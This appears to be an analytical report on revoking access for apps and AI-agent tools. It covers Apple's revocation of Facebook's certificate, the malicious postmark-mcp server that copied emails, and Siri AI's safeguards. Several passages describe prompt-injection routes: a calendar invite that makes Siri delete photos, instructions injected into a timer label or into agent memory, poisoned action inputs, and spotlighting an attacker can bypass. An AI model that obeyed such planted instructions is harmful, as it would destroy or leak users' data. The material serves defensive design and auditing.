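The effect of revoking a certificate depends on how the app was distributed. An organisation signs in-house apps with its enterprise certificate and distributes them to its own staff outside the App Store. These apps stop opening if Apple revokes that certificate, as Apple's *Certificates* explains. Apple re-signs App Store apps itself, so revoking the developer's certificate blocks new uploads but does not affect existing apps while the developer remains a member of Apple's developer program. *"One more thing…" and 76,000 Words*, by the law firm Freeths, describes Apple's power over certificates as a "kill switch" that can disable apps on users' devices. That is a fair description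 for in-house apps, but Apple's documentation does not support it for App Store apps whose developers are still members.

Apple can also revoke a developer's Network Extension entitlement without banning the app. The developer agreement lets it do so at any time, at its sole discretion. But the clause does not mention installed copies, which carry the entitlement inside their code signature. Apple would probably refuse the entitlement in the next version, while the old version could keep using it until the user deleted or updated the app. An agent host has finer control, because it can take one tool away from the model and leave the rest of the server in use.

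### Facebook Research and the enterprise certificate

In January 2019, TechCrunch revealed that Facebook was paying people to install Facebook Research, an iPhone VPN app that collected their data. Participants were aged 13 to 35 and received up to $20 a month, plus referral payments, according to SensorsTechForum's *Facebook Research VPN Pays Teens $20 to Get Root Access to Devices*. They also installed a root certificate, which could let Facebook decrypt their HTTPS traffic.

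Facebook signed the app with its enterprise certificate to distribute it outside the App Store. On 30 January, Apple revoked the certificate. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019), Apple called the distribution to consumers "a clear breach" of its agreement with Facebook.

The revocation also stopped Facebook's other in-house apps. TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019) reports that employees' apps for arranging transport, testing unreleased software and ordering lunch no longer worked. Facebook told reporters that its consumer services were unaffected, according to Firstpost (2019).

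Apple could revoke the certificate without cooperation from Facebook or the people who had the app on their phones. But revoking it disabled everything Facebook had signed with it, so Apple could not stop Facebook Research alone this way. Employees who had no part in the project lost their tools, while the public Facebook app, which had far more users, kept working. How much the revocation helped participants is harder to measure, because Facebook was already ending the project on iOS.

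Apple restored Facebook's certificate on 31 January. The same day, it revoked Google's over a similar research app, Screenwise Meter, and restored it after about five hours, according to AppleInsider's *Apple restores Google enterprise developer certificate after five-hour ban*. These short bans were more a warning to two large companies than lasting protection against them.

Facebook's apps stopped faster than Apple's current documentation suggests. A phone checks an in-house app's certificate when the user first opens the app, and Apple says the phone then stores the result for three to seven days. It does not check again until that period has passed and the phone has restarted. A revoked app could therefore run for a week, or much longer if nobody restarts the phone. Apple may have changed the process since 2019, or it may have a faster, undocumented method.

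Revoking the enterprise certificate would not remove the separate root certificate. Apple tells users who want to remove a root certificate by hand to find its profile in Settings. If it stays on the phone, it is a risk whenever someone who holds its key can intercept the phone's connections. The user's decision to trust an in-house developer can also outlast the app, because it remains in force until the user deletes all of that developer's apps, according to Apple's *Install custom enterprise apps on iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*.

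Central revocation can also disable the wrong software. Setapp's *What if your app stopped working?* describes a Mac developer whose apps all stopped working after Apple revoked the developer's certificates by mistake. Customers who tried to open the apps saw a malware warning, and the developer did not know whether the business would survive.

### The malicious postmark-mcp server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as invoices and password resets. It publishes a tool server on GitHub that lets agents send these emails. On 15 September 2025, a developer called phanpak uploaded a copy to the npm package store under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at giftshop.club. The Hacker News reports these dates and a total of 1,643 downloads.

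The security company Koi noticed the change and contacted the developer, who deleted the package without replying. On 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared, OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed it as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the server and that it was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. These numbers are weak because Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, a poor guide to the number of users, and assumed that a fifth of them led to active use. Koi also sells protection against such packages.

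If the upload date is right, the tool's 15 harmless versions all appeared within about two days, though Koi describes it as a trusted tool that later became malicious. A company that blocked the installation of new packages for their first month would have avoided this one.

### Four ways to cut off an agent's tool

| Action | Who can take it | How soon it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
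| Disable the tool | The user or administrator of the host | At the next call, if the host checks its current list | Other computers, and a server process that is still running |
| Revoke the token | The account holder or the service that issued it | Often at the next request, sometimes only when the token expires | Local files and other credentials |
| Remove the server from a registry | The publisher or the registry's operator | Immediately, for new downloads from that registry | Every installed copy |
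| Block it across installations | An organisation, on its own computers | When each computer next receives the policy | Everyone outside the organisation |

**Disabling the tool** is the quickest step for one user. The hosts that Li and Gao studied have switches for whole servers, and some displays add switches for single tools. With `postmark-mcp`, disabling the tool would have stopped the copying on that user's computer, because the malicious line ran only when the agent sent an email. If a local server worked in the background, the user would also have to stop its process and start a new conversation in case the host still accepted calls to the removed tool.

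**Revoking the token** also affects copies of the server that the company has not found. The server needs the token to send mail through the company's Postmark account, so once the company revokes it, every copy that uses it can no longer do so.

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. If the service looks up each token in its own records, the next request fails. Other services check only the token's signature and expiry date, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. If the token lasts an hour, access continues for at most an hour after revocation, or half an hour on average if the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life. Many programs also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential they can exchange for new access tokens. Revoking only the access token lets such a program get another.

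Revoking a token can be as blunt as Apple's action against Facebook. If five tool servers share a token, revoking it stops all five, so an administrator may hesitate to do it. Giving each server its own token avoids the problem.

**Removing the server from a registry** protects only future users. Koi warned that people who had installed `postmark-mcp` were still leaking emails after it disappeared from npm. Other directories may keep their own listings or copies. The suspected attacker deleted the package from npm, and Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports that Koi's Idan Dardikman suspected this was an attempt to destroy evidence. A registry can reduce the harm from such a deletion by keeping a copy for investigators and publishing a warning in place of the package. The OSV record partly makes up for the missing package page by listing the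 package name and first malicious version in a form that security scanners can search for.

**Blocking a server across installations** comes closest to what Apple did, but no company controls every agent host. An organisation can uninstall a package from its own computers and use host settings to block reinstallation. A laptop that is switched off won't receive these changes until it reconnects.

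A firewall on the users' computers would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp` from leaking their email. Postmark's mail system sent the blind copies, so those computers never had to contact giftshop.club. Only Postmark could have stopped the leak for every victim at once, by refusing to deliver mail to that address. For other attacks, too, the service that holds the account may be a better place for an off-switch than the host or the registry.

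An industry-wide blocklist could give agent hosts some of Apple's power. But whoever ran the list could use it to disable a competitor's tool, or could disable a tool by mistake, as happened with the Mac developer's apps. Hosts could limit these risks by letting each organisation choose its lists and override entries, though some organisations would then override correct entries.

A grant can expire without a central authority to revoke it. Apple's provisioning profiles for in-house apps expire after 12 months, and an app will not open without a valid one. Agent grants could also expire unless someone renewed them, which would at least end the forgotten ones.

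### What survives revocation

**Copied data** stays with whoever received it. Removing a managed iPhone app deletes the data it stored on the phone, but not what it sent to its developer. Apple's developer agreement requires developers who lose a school's permission to destroy its class lists within 30 days, but the agreement's terms for network apps set no such deadline.

The leaked emails may contain long-lived credentials such as passwords and access keys, so Koi told victims to replace any that might have passed through the server. Victims should stop the leak first, because if a company resets its passwords while `postmark-mcp` is still sending its mail, the attacker may receive the reset links.

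A tool with enough authority can also create its own means of access. It might add a second access key to an account or set up a rule that forwards incoming mail, and either would keep working after the original token is revoked.

**Saved instructions and agent memory** have no close equivalent in a VPN app. Some hosts keep notes between conversations, or load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. A malicious tool could return text that led the model to save "always copy invoices to this address" in either place. That instruction would remain after the user uninstalled the tool, and the model might later treat it as the user's own preference. A host could make such instructions easier to find by recording which tool's output was in the context when the model wrote each note.

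Each **completed action** needs its own decision about whether to undo it. Nobody can unsend an email. A developer can reverse a merged code change, but a customer may already have installed the faulty version. Other changes may be harmless or useful, so undoing everything the agent did could cause more damage.

### A revocation drill

A team can practise revoking a grant with a harmless test server that has its own account and runs on several computers. Before the exercise, an organiser hides leftovers for the team to find and saves copies of the server's tokens. The time limits below are suggestions.

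| Step | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Revoke the server's tokens, including refresh tokens | Within five minutes, the saved copies fail for every operation they used to allow |
| 2. Disable the tool in every host | Ten calls from a conversation that has already used the tool all fail, and the server's log shows no new calls |
| 3. Save the logs and a copy of the package, then uninstall the server | After a restart, no process belongs to the server, and the network log shows no connection from it for 24 hours |
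| 4. Block reinstallation | Attempts to install it by name, from a saved file and by web address fail on every test computer, including one that was off when the block went out |
| 5. Search for leftovers | The team finds every planted item, including a note in the agent's memory, a scheduled script, an extra access key and a root certificate |
| 6. Replace exposed credentials | Every old credential fails, and every program that needs a new one works |
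| 7. Review completed actions | Someone has marked every change in the service's own log as kept, reversed or irreversible |

The team should revoke the tokens first because it can do so before it knows where every copy of the server is. Steps 2 and 3 should follow at once, since a local server may still be able to read files. The organiser should also time the first four steps together, because at Koi's lowest estimate `postmark-mcp` was copying about 125 emails an hour.

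## How Apple grants app actions to Siri and plug-ins to chatbots

Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, in June 2026. The assistant's language model chooses among actions that other companies' apps offer. This makes iOS an agent host, so Apple now has to deal with prompt injection, as the makers of other agent hosts do.

### From app action to Siri tool

Developers offer their apps' actions to Siri through a framework called App Intents. An app intent describes one action and its inputs, and contains the code that carries it out. At first, Siri AI's model could mainly use intents that followed a schema, Apple's template for a common kind of action in a predefined domain such as mail, photos or calendars.

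Many apps do not fit those domains. Morgan (2026), in *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*, describes the problem for Elite Hoops, an app for basketball coaches. A coach could already ask Siri to add a player, and Siri would ask for any missing details. To add the player and then open the team, the coach needed a shortcut that someone had already built.

On 3 November 2026, Apple opened a developer preview that lets any app offer custom actions to Siri AI, according to the announcement quoted in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026). Once Morgan marks the existing intents as tools, a coach should be able to ask Siri to add Maya to the Tigers as a point guard, number 12, and then open the team. Siri would find the team, fill in Maya's details and run both actions.

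The preview also lets developers include skills in an app, which are text files that explain how to use the app's tools together. Siri receives each skill's name and description, and loads the full instructions when a request seems to need them.

Customers cannot use any of this yet. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that developers can test their tools internally and that Apple will accept them in the App Store from spring 2027. On the same day, *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (AppleInsider, 2026) reported that Apple's John Ternus wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once Apple is sure that users understand the risks.

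Apple's engineers gave more detail in online question sessions that week. The notes in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26* (Gubarenko, 2026) and *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs* (Voorhees, 2026) give the same figures for the two limits below.

| Rule in the preview | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 tools per app | How many actions Siri can choose from in one app | What each action can do |
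| At most 32 tool calls within a skill | The length of a chain | How many items one call can change |
| Developers must opt each intent in | Which existing actions the model can reach | Whether the user wants Siri to have them |
| Custom tools are available only in context | When Siri can use them | Who wrote the content that provides the context |

The limit of 40 would exclude GitHub's full tool server, which has 83 tools. Apple's engineers advised developers to offer only what users need, because extra tools can make Siri's choices less reliable. They gave a similar reason for the opt-in, saying that an action that works with a fixed phrase may fail when a model has to recognise it from unusual wording. Both rules reduce what an attacker can reach, although Apple did not present them as security measures.

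The context rule has no equivalent in MCP, where a host can give the model every connected server's tools for every request. Siri can use a custom tool if the user names the app, has it on screen, or has one of its Live Activities running (a live display such as the progress of a taxi ride). A tool also becomes available if a search returns some of the app's content. A stranger may have written that content, so a search that returns a message could perhaps give Siri both the instructions in the message and the messaging app's tools to carry them out.

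Siri needs a connection to use these tools. It sends the tool information and inputs to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for handling AI requests privately.

### Deleting a photo through Siri

Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk at its 2026 developer conference, uses an invented social network for tea drinkers called Loose Leaf. One of the app's actions deletes photos. Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to delete them, and the user then asks Siri about the week ahead. Apple's safeguards would work like this:

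1. Before release, the developer gives `DeletePhotoIntent` Apple's `deleteAssets` schema. The intent inherits a risk label that marks its effect as destructive, as well as a default rule for use on a locked phone.
2. Siri's model reads the calendar. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it selects the delete action and fills in which photos to delete.
3. Before any of the app's code runs, iOS combines the risk label with the current state of the system to decide how risky this call is.
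4. If iOS considers the risk high, it asks the user to confirm. If the user refuses, the action never starts.
5. If the phone is locked and the action requires authentication, the user must also unlock it.
6. The app deletes the photos.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate checks, and Apple does not specify their order. Confirmation protects against text that misleads the model, while the lock-screen rule protects against someone who has picked up the phone.

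Apple does not list the conditions that iOS considers in step 3, but it explains why a fixed label is not enough. Even setting a timer can be risky, because the timer schema has an optional text label, and an injected instruction could cause the model to write further instructions there. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, those instructions enter a new conversation. iOS therefore requires confirmation for such an action only in some circumstances.

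Apple promises only that riskier actions are more likely to need confirmation. This should produce fewer prompts than asking every time, and so less approval fatigue. It also makes the safeguard harder to test, because an auditor who sees a prompt once cannot assume that the next call will produce one.

Even when a confirmation prompt appears, it may not reveal the attack. Apple distinguishes two effects of prompt injection. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the model chooses, so a user who asked for a summary might see a request to delete photos, which should look odd. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the action's inputs. A user who asked to message their mother would expect to confirm a message and might not notice that it was going to someone else.

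The number of prompts is also a poor measure of how much damage an action can do. In Apple's sample code, `DeletePhotoIntent` accepts a list of photos, and Apple's engineers recommend such batch actions over repeated calls. One confirmation could therefore cover hundreds of photos. Developers can reduce the harm from a mistaken confirmation by making the action reversible, which *App Intents updates*, from Apple, lists as a supported option.

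### What developers can change

Developers can make a schema's lock-screen rule stricter but not weaker. If they try to weaken it, the build fails and Xcode shows the minimum policy allowed. This is a better safeguard than MCP's annotations, which are only hints.

Confirmation depends more on the developer. In *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Cancio, 2026), an Apple engineer explains that Siri assumes an app's content is private to the user and may skip confirmation when changing it. Siri may ask before changing a lunch event that has other attendees, but only if the developer has declared that the event is shared. Forgetting that declaration makes a prompt less likely but doesn't break any rule. MCP's defaults for unlabelled tools are more cautious.

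Custom actions raise a harder question, because there is no schema from which to inherit anything:

| Safeguard | Action with a schema | Custom action |
|---|---|---|
| Risk label | Comes from the schema | Apple assigns one, by a method it does not explain |
| Lock-screen rule | The developer can only make it stricter | The developer chooses it |
| Confirmation from iOS | Depends on the label and current conditions | Also depends on both, but the label is unknown |
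| Confirmation from the app | The developer can add it | The developer can add it |

Apple says in the security talk that every intent has risk data based on its side effects, but also that this data technically belongs to the schemas. It does not say what happens when an intent has no schema. The talk came out five months before the preview. During the preview, developers replying to zulfishah in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* could not tell whether Siri AI worked with actions that had no schema.

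Apple could treat every custom action as destructive, which would be safe but would add many needless prompts. It could instead have a model estimate the risk from the developer's description, but a vague or misleading description might lower the estimate. Until Apple explains its method, a developer whose custom action deletes or sends something should have the app ask for confirmation itself, using the App Intents function `requestConfirmation`. The app can call this function every time or only under conditions the developer sets. Because the request is part of the app's own code, it does not depend on Apple's label.

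An auditor can test the label indirectly by creating a custom action that deletes dummy records without the app's own confirmation, then calling the action through Siri several times. Some calls should follow a plain request, and others a request that makes Siri read an outsider's message. If Siri never asks for confirmation, users will get one only if the app provides it.

### Deterministic and probabilistic protections

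Apple advises developers to rely first on deterministic protections, which ordinary code enforces the same way each time, because their guarantees are easier to audit. Probabilistic protections make an attack less likely to work, but they depend on how the model responds.

Apple illustrates both with its Foundation Models framework, which lets developers build their own agents inside their apps. The agent in the Loose Leaf app can order tea, so a mistaken call could cost the user money. The developer can cover all of the agent's tools with one check, `onToolCall`, which runs after the model requests a tool and before the tool starts. If the user does not approve the order, the check returns an error and the tool cannot run.

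The framework can also alter the text before it reaches the model. Loose Leaf retrieves posts from a public feed, where anyone could plant an instruction. The developer puts markers around those posts to label them as untrusted for the model, a technique called spotlighting. Apple calls this probabilistic, because an attacker could write a post that causes the model to ignore the markers.

The same part of the framework can redact private details by replacing them with a placeholder. Redaction is stronger than spotlighting if the code recognises every private detail, because data that never reaches the model cannot leak through it. A developer has to reapply redaction or spotlighting each time the model runs, since the altered text lasts for only one step of the agent's loop.

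Apple's engineers told developers that a skill guides Siri but does not guarantee the order of its actions or stop it from calling a tool directly. In Morgan's sample skill, Siri is instructed to clarify an ambiguous recipient before sharing a coach's plans. That should help when the recipient is unclear, but it would not reliably stop an injected instruction. If one step must always come before another, Apple advises developers to combine them in a single tool. For example, a developer could put an identity check and a payment in one action so that Siri cannot make the payment without the check.

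Apple calls indirect prompt injection "an active research area" and advises developers to assess their apps' exposure and reduce the risk. It also cites Willison's lethal trifecta, but broadens the third element from external communication to any action with side effects, much as Meta's Rule of Two does.

### Plug-ins inside chatbot apps

Chatbot apps from companies other than Apple can also offer plug-ins on the iPhone. iOS cannot apply its risk labels to these plug-ins, and Apple relies on App Review instead. Guideline 4.7 allows apps to offer chatbots, plug-ins, small web-based programs and some games that are not part of the app Apple reviewed. The app's developer is responsible for all of them, and Apple can reject the whole app if one plug-in breaks the guidelines.

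Two of Apple's rules limit what the app may pass on:

- **Guideline 4.7.2** forbids the app to expose iOS's own programming interfaces or technologies to a plug-in without Apple's permission.
- **Guideline 4.7.3** forbids it to share data or privacy permissions with any individual plug-in "without explicit user consent in each instance".

Suppose a user lets a chatbot app read their contacts, then adds a travel plug-in. The app may not give the plug-in direct access to the iPhone's contacts interface unless Apple agrees. The user's earlier permission covers only the app, so the app also may not rely on it to send the plug-in a friend's address.

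The phrase "in each instance" could mean once for each plug-in or every time data is shared. The first reading resembles the consent screen for connecting an online account. The second would protect the user better in principle, but a plug-in that made 20 calls would produce 20 prompts.

iOS does not technically enforce either rule. It grants access to contacts to the whole app, so it cannot distinguish the app reading an address for itself from the app reading it for a plug-in. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the chatbot app holds permissions that its plug-ins lack. Guideline 4.7.2 also does little to restrict remote plug-ins. A travel company's server needs no iOS interface if the chatbot sends it the user's plans as text, so the consent rule is the main protection.

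Apple's guideline 4.7.4 requires the app to provide an index of the software it offers, with links to every item, which would help an auditor. Another rule forbids apps to display plug-ins in an interface that resembles the App Store or is a general-interest collection. A chatbot company with thousands of plug-ins has to satisfy both rules, but the guidelines do not define the difference between a permitted index and a forbidden store.

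### Which network safeguards reappear

| Safeguard for network providers | Siri tools | Plug-ins in chatbot apps |
|---|---|---|
| A signed app from an identified developer | Yes | Only for the chatbot app |
| An entitlement for the specific power | None described; the developer opts in through code | No; exposing iOS interfaces needs Apple's permission |
| Managed or supervised devices for some types | None described | No |
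| Powers divided by type | Yes, for actions with a schema | No |
| Consent before use | For some actions, when iOS judges the risk high | Required by guideline 4.7.3 |
| A sandbox that separates reading from sending | None described | No |
| App Review | Yes, from spring 2027 | Of the chatbot app, whose developer answers for its plug-ins |

Schemas most closely resemble provider types. Both divide a broad power into kinds whose purpose Apple understands, so Apple can set suitable restrictions in advance. They also fail in a similar way. Developers who could not get a content filter used a packet tunnel instead, and developers whose apps fit no schema can now use a custom action. A custom action is more general than a schema and inherits fewer restrictions. Apple's engineers still recommend a schema where one fits, because Apple has already tested how Siri uses it.

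Under Apple's Guideline 2.5.11, which predates the preview, developers should offer only Siri actions that users would expect from the app. A meal-planning app, for example, should not offer to start a workout. The rule names two older systems, SiriKit and Shortcuts. If Apple extends it to custom tools, reviewers could use it to reject an app whose tools have little to do with its purpose.

The consent step has changed more. Unlike the fixed VPN prompt, Siri's confirmation concerns a single action and can include titles and images that the app supplies. These can help the user see, for example, which photo Siri is about to delete. But a careless developer can leave two different items looking alike, so an auditor should check that users can tell them apart.

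The missing sandbox matters most when the app's own developer is dishonest. A Siri tool receives inputs that the model chooses, possibly from the user's messages or calendar, and the app can ordinarily send them to its own server. A malicious fitness app could define a free-text input called "background" with a description that makes Siri more likely to include health details from an email. Private Cloud Compute protects the data while Apple's servers process it, but not after the app receives it. Risk labels might not help either, because recording a workout looks harmless.

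Skills raise a related concern, but they are included in the app, so Apple's reviewers can examine a fixed text. The text that a tool returns can come from the developer's server and change at any time.

### Requests for a policy check and an audit record

Some developers want a check that covers every action Siri takes. In the forum post *Enhancement*, a developer asked Apple to add one that runs just before an app's code. The check would receive the action, its inputs, the agent making the call, the session and any signs of risk. It would then allow the action, allow it with a warning, block it or ask the user. Each decision would leave a record on the device.

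The post proposes a default for each kind of action. Reading a calendar would normally be allowed, deleting data would need at least a firm confirmation, and payments would always need one. The developer makes a similar product for coding agents and so has a commercial interest in the idea. Apple had not replied by 18 August 2026.

In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, another developer asked whether an app can declare how sensitive an action is, require stronger authentication and show users a record of what Siri did for them. The developer also asked what happens when a chain of actions fails halfway. An Apple support engineer replied that the question-and-answer session covered a different framework and suggested asking in the main forums.

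Apple's existing features meet some of these requests. A reply in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* points to confirmations and authentication, which iOS can trigger and developers can partly configure. A developer can also have an app record its own actions, but not the rest of the chain. If Siri reads a malicious email and then triggers a payment in a banking app, the bank's developer can log the payment but not the email that caused it. `onToolCall` provides the check developers want, but only for agents they build themselves.

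A check run by an outside company would resemble a content filter for actions. It would inspect each action and allow or block it, so it would see some of the user's most private requests. Apple could restrict it as it restricts a filter's data provider, letting it block a payment but not report the payment to its developer. The audit record is harder to fit into that design, because keeping one is a form of monitoring. If the record stayed on the phone, as the first developer proposes, the owner could investigate an unexpected payment without giving the checking company a history of everything they asked Siri to do.
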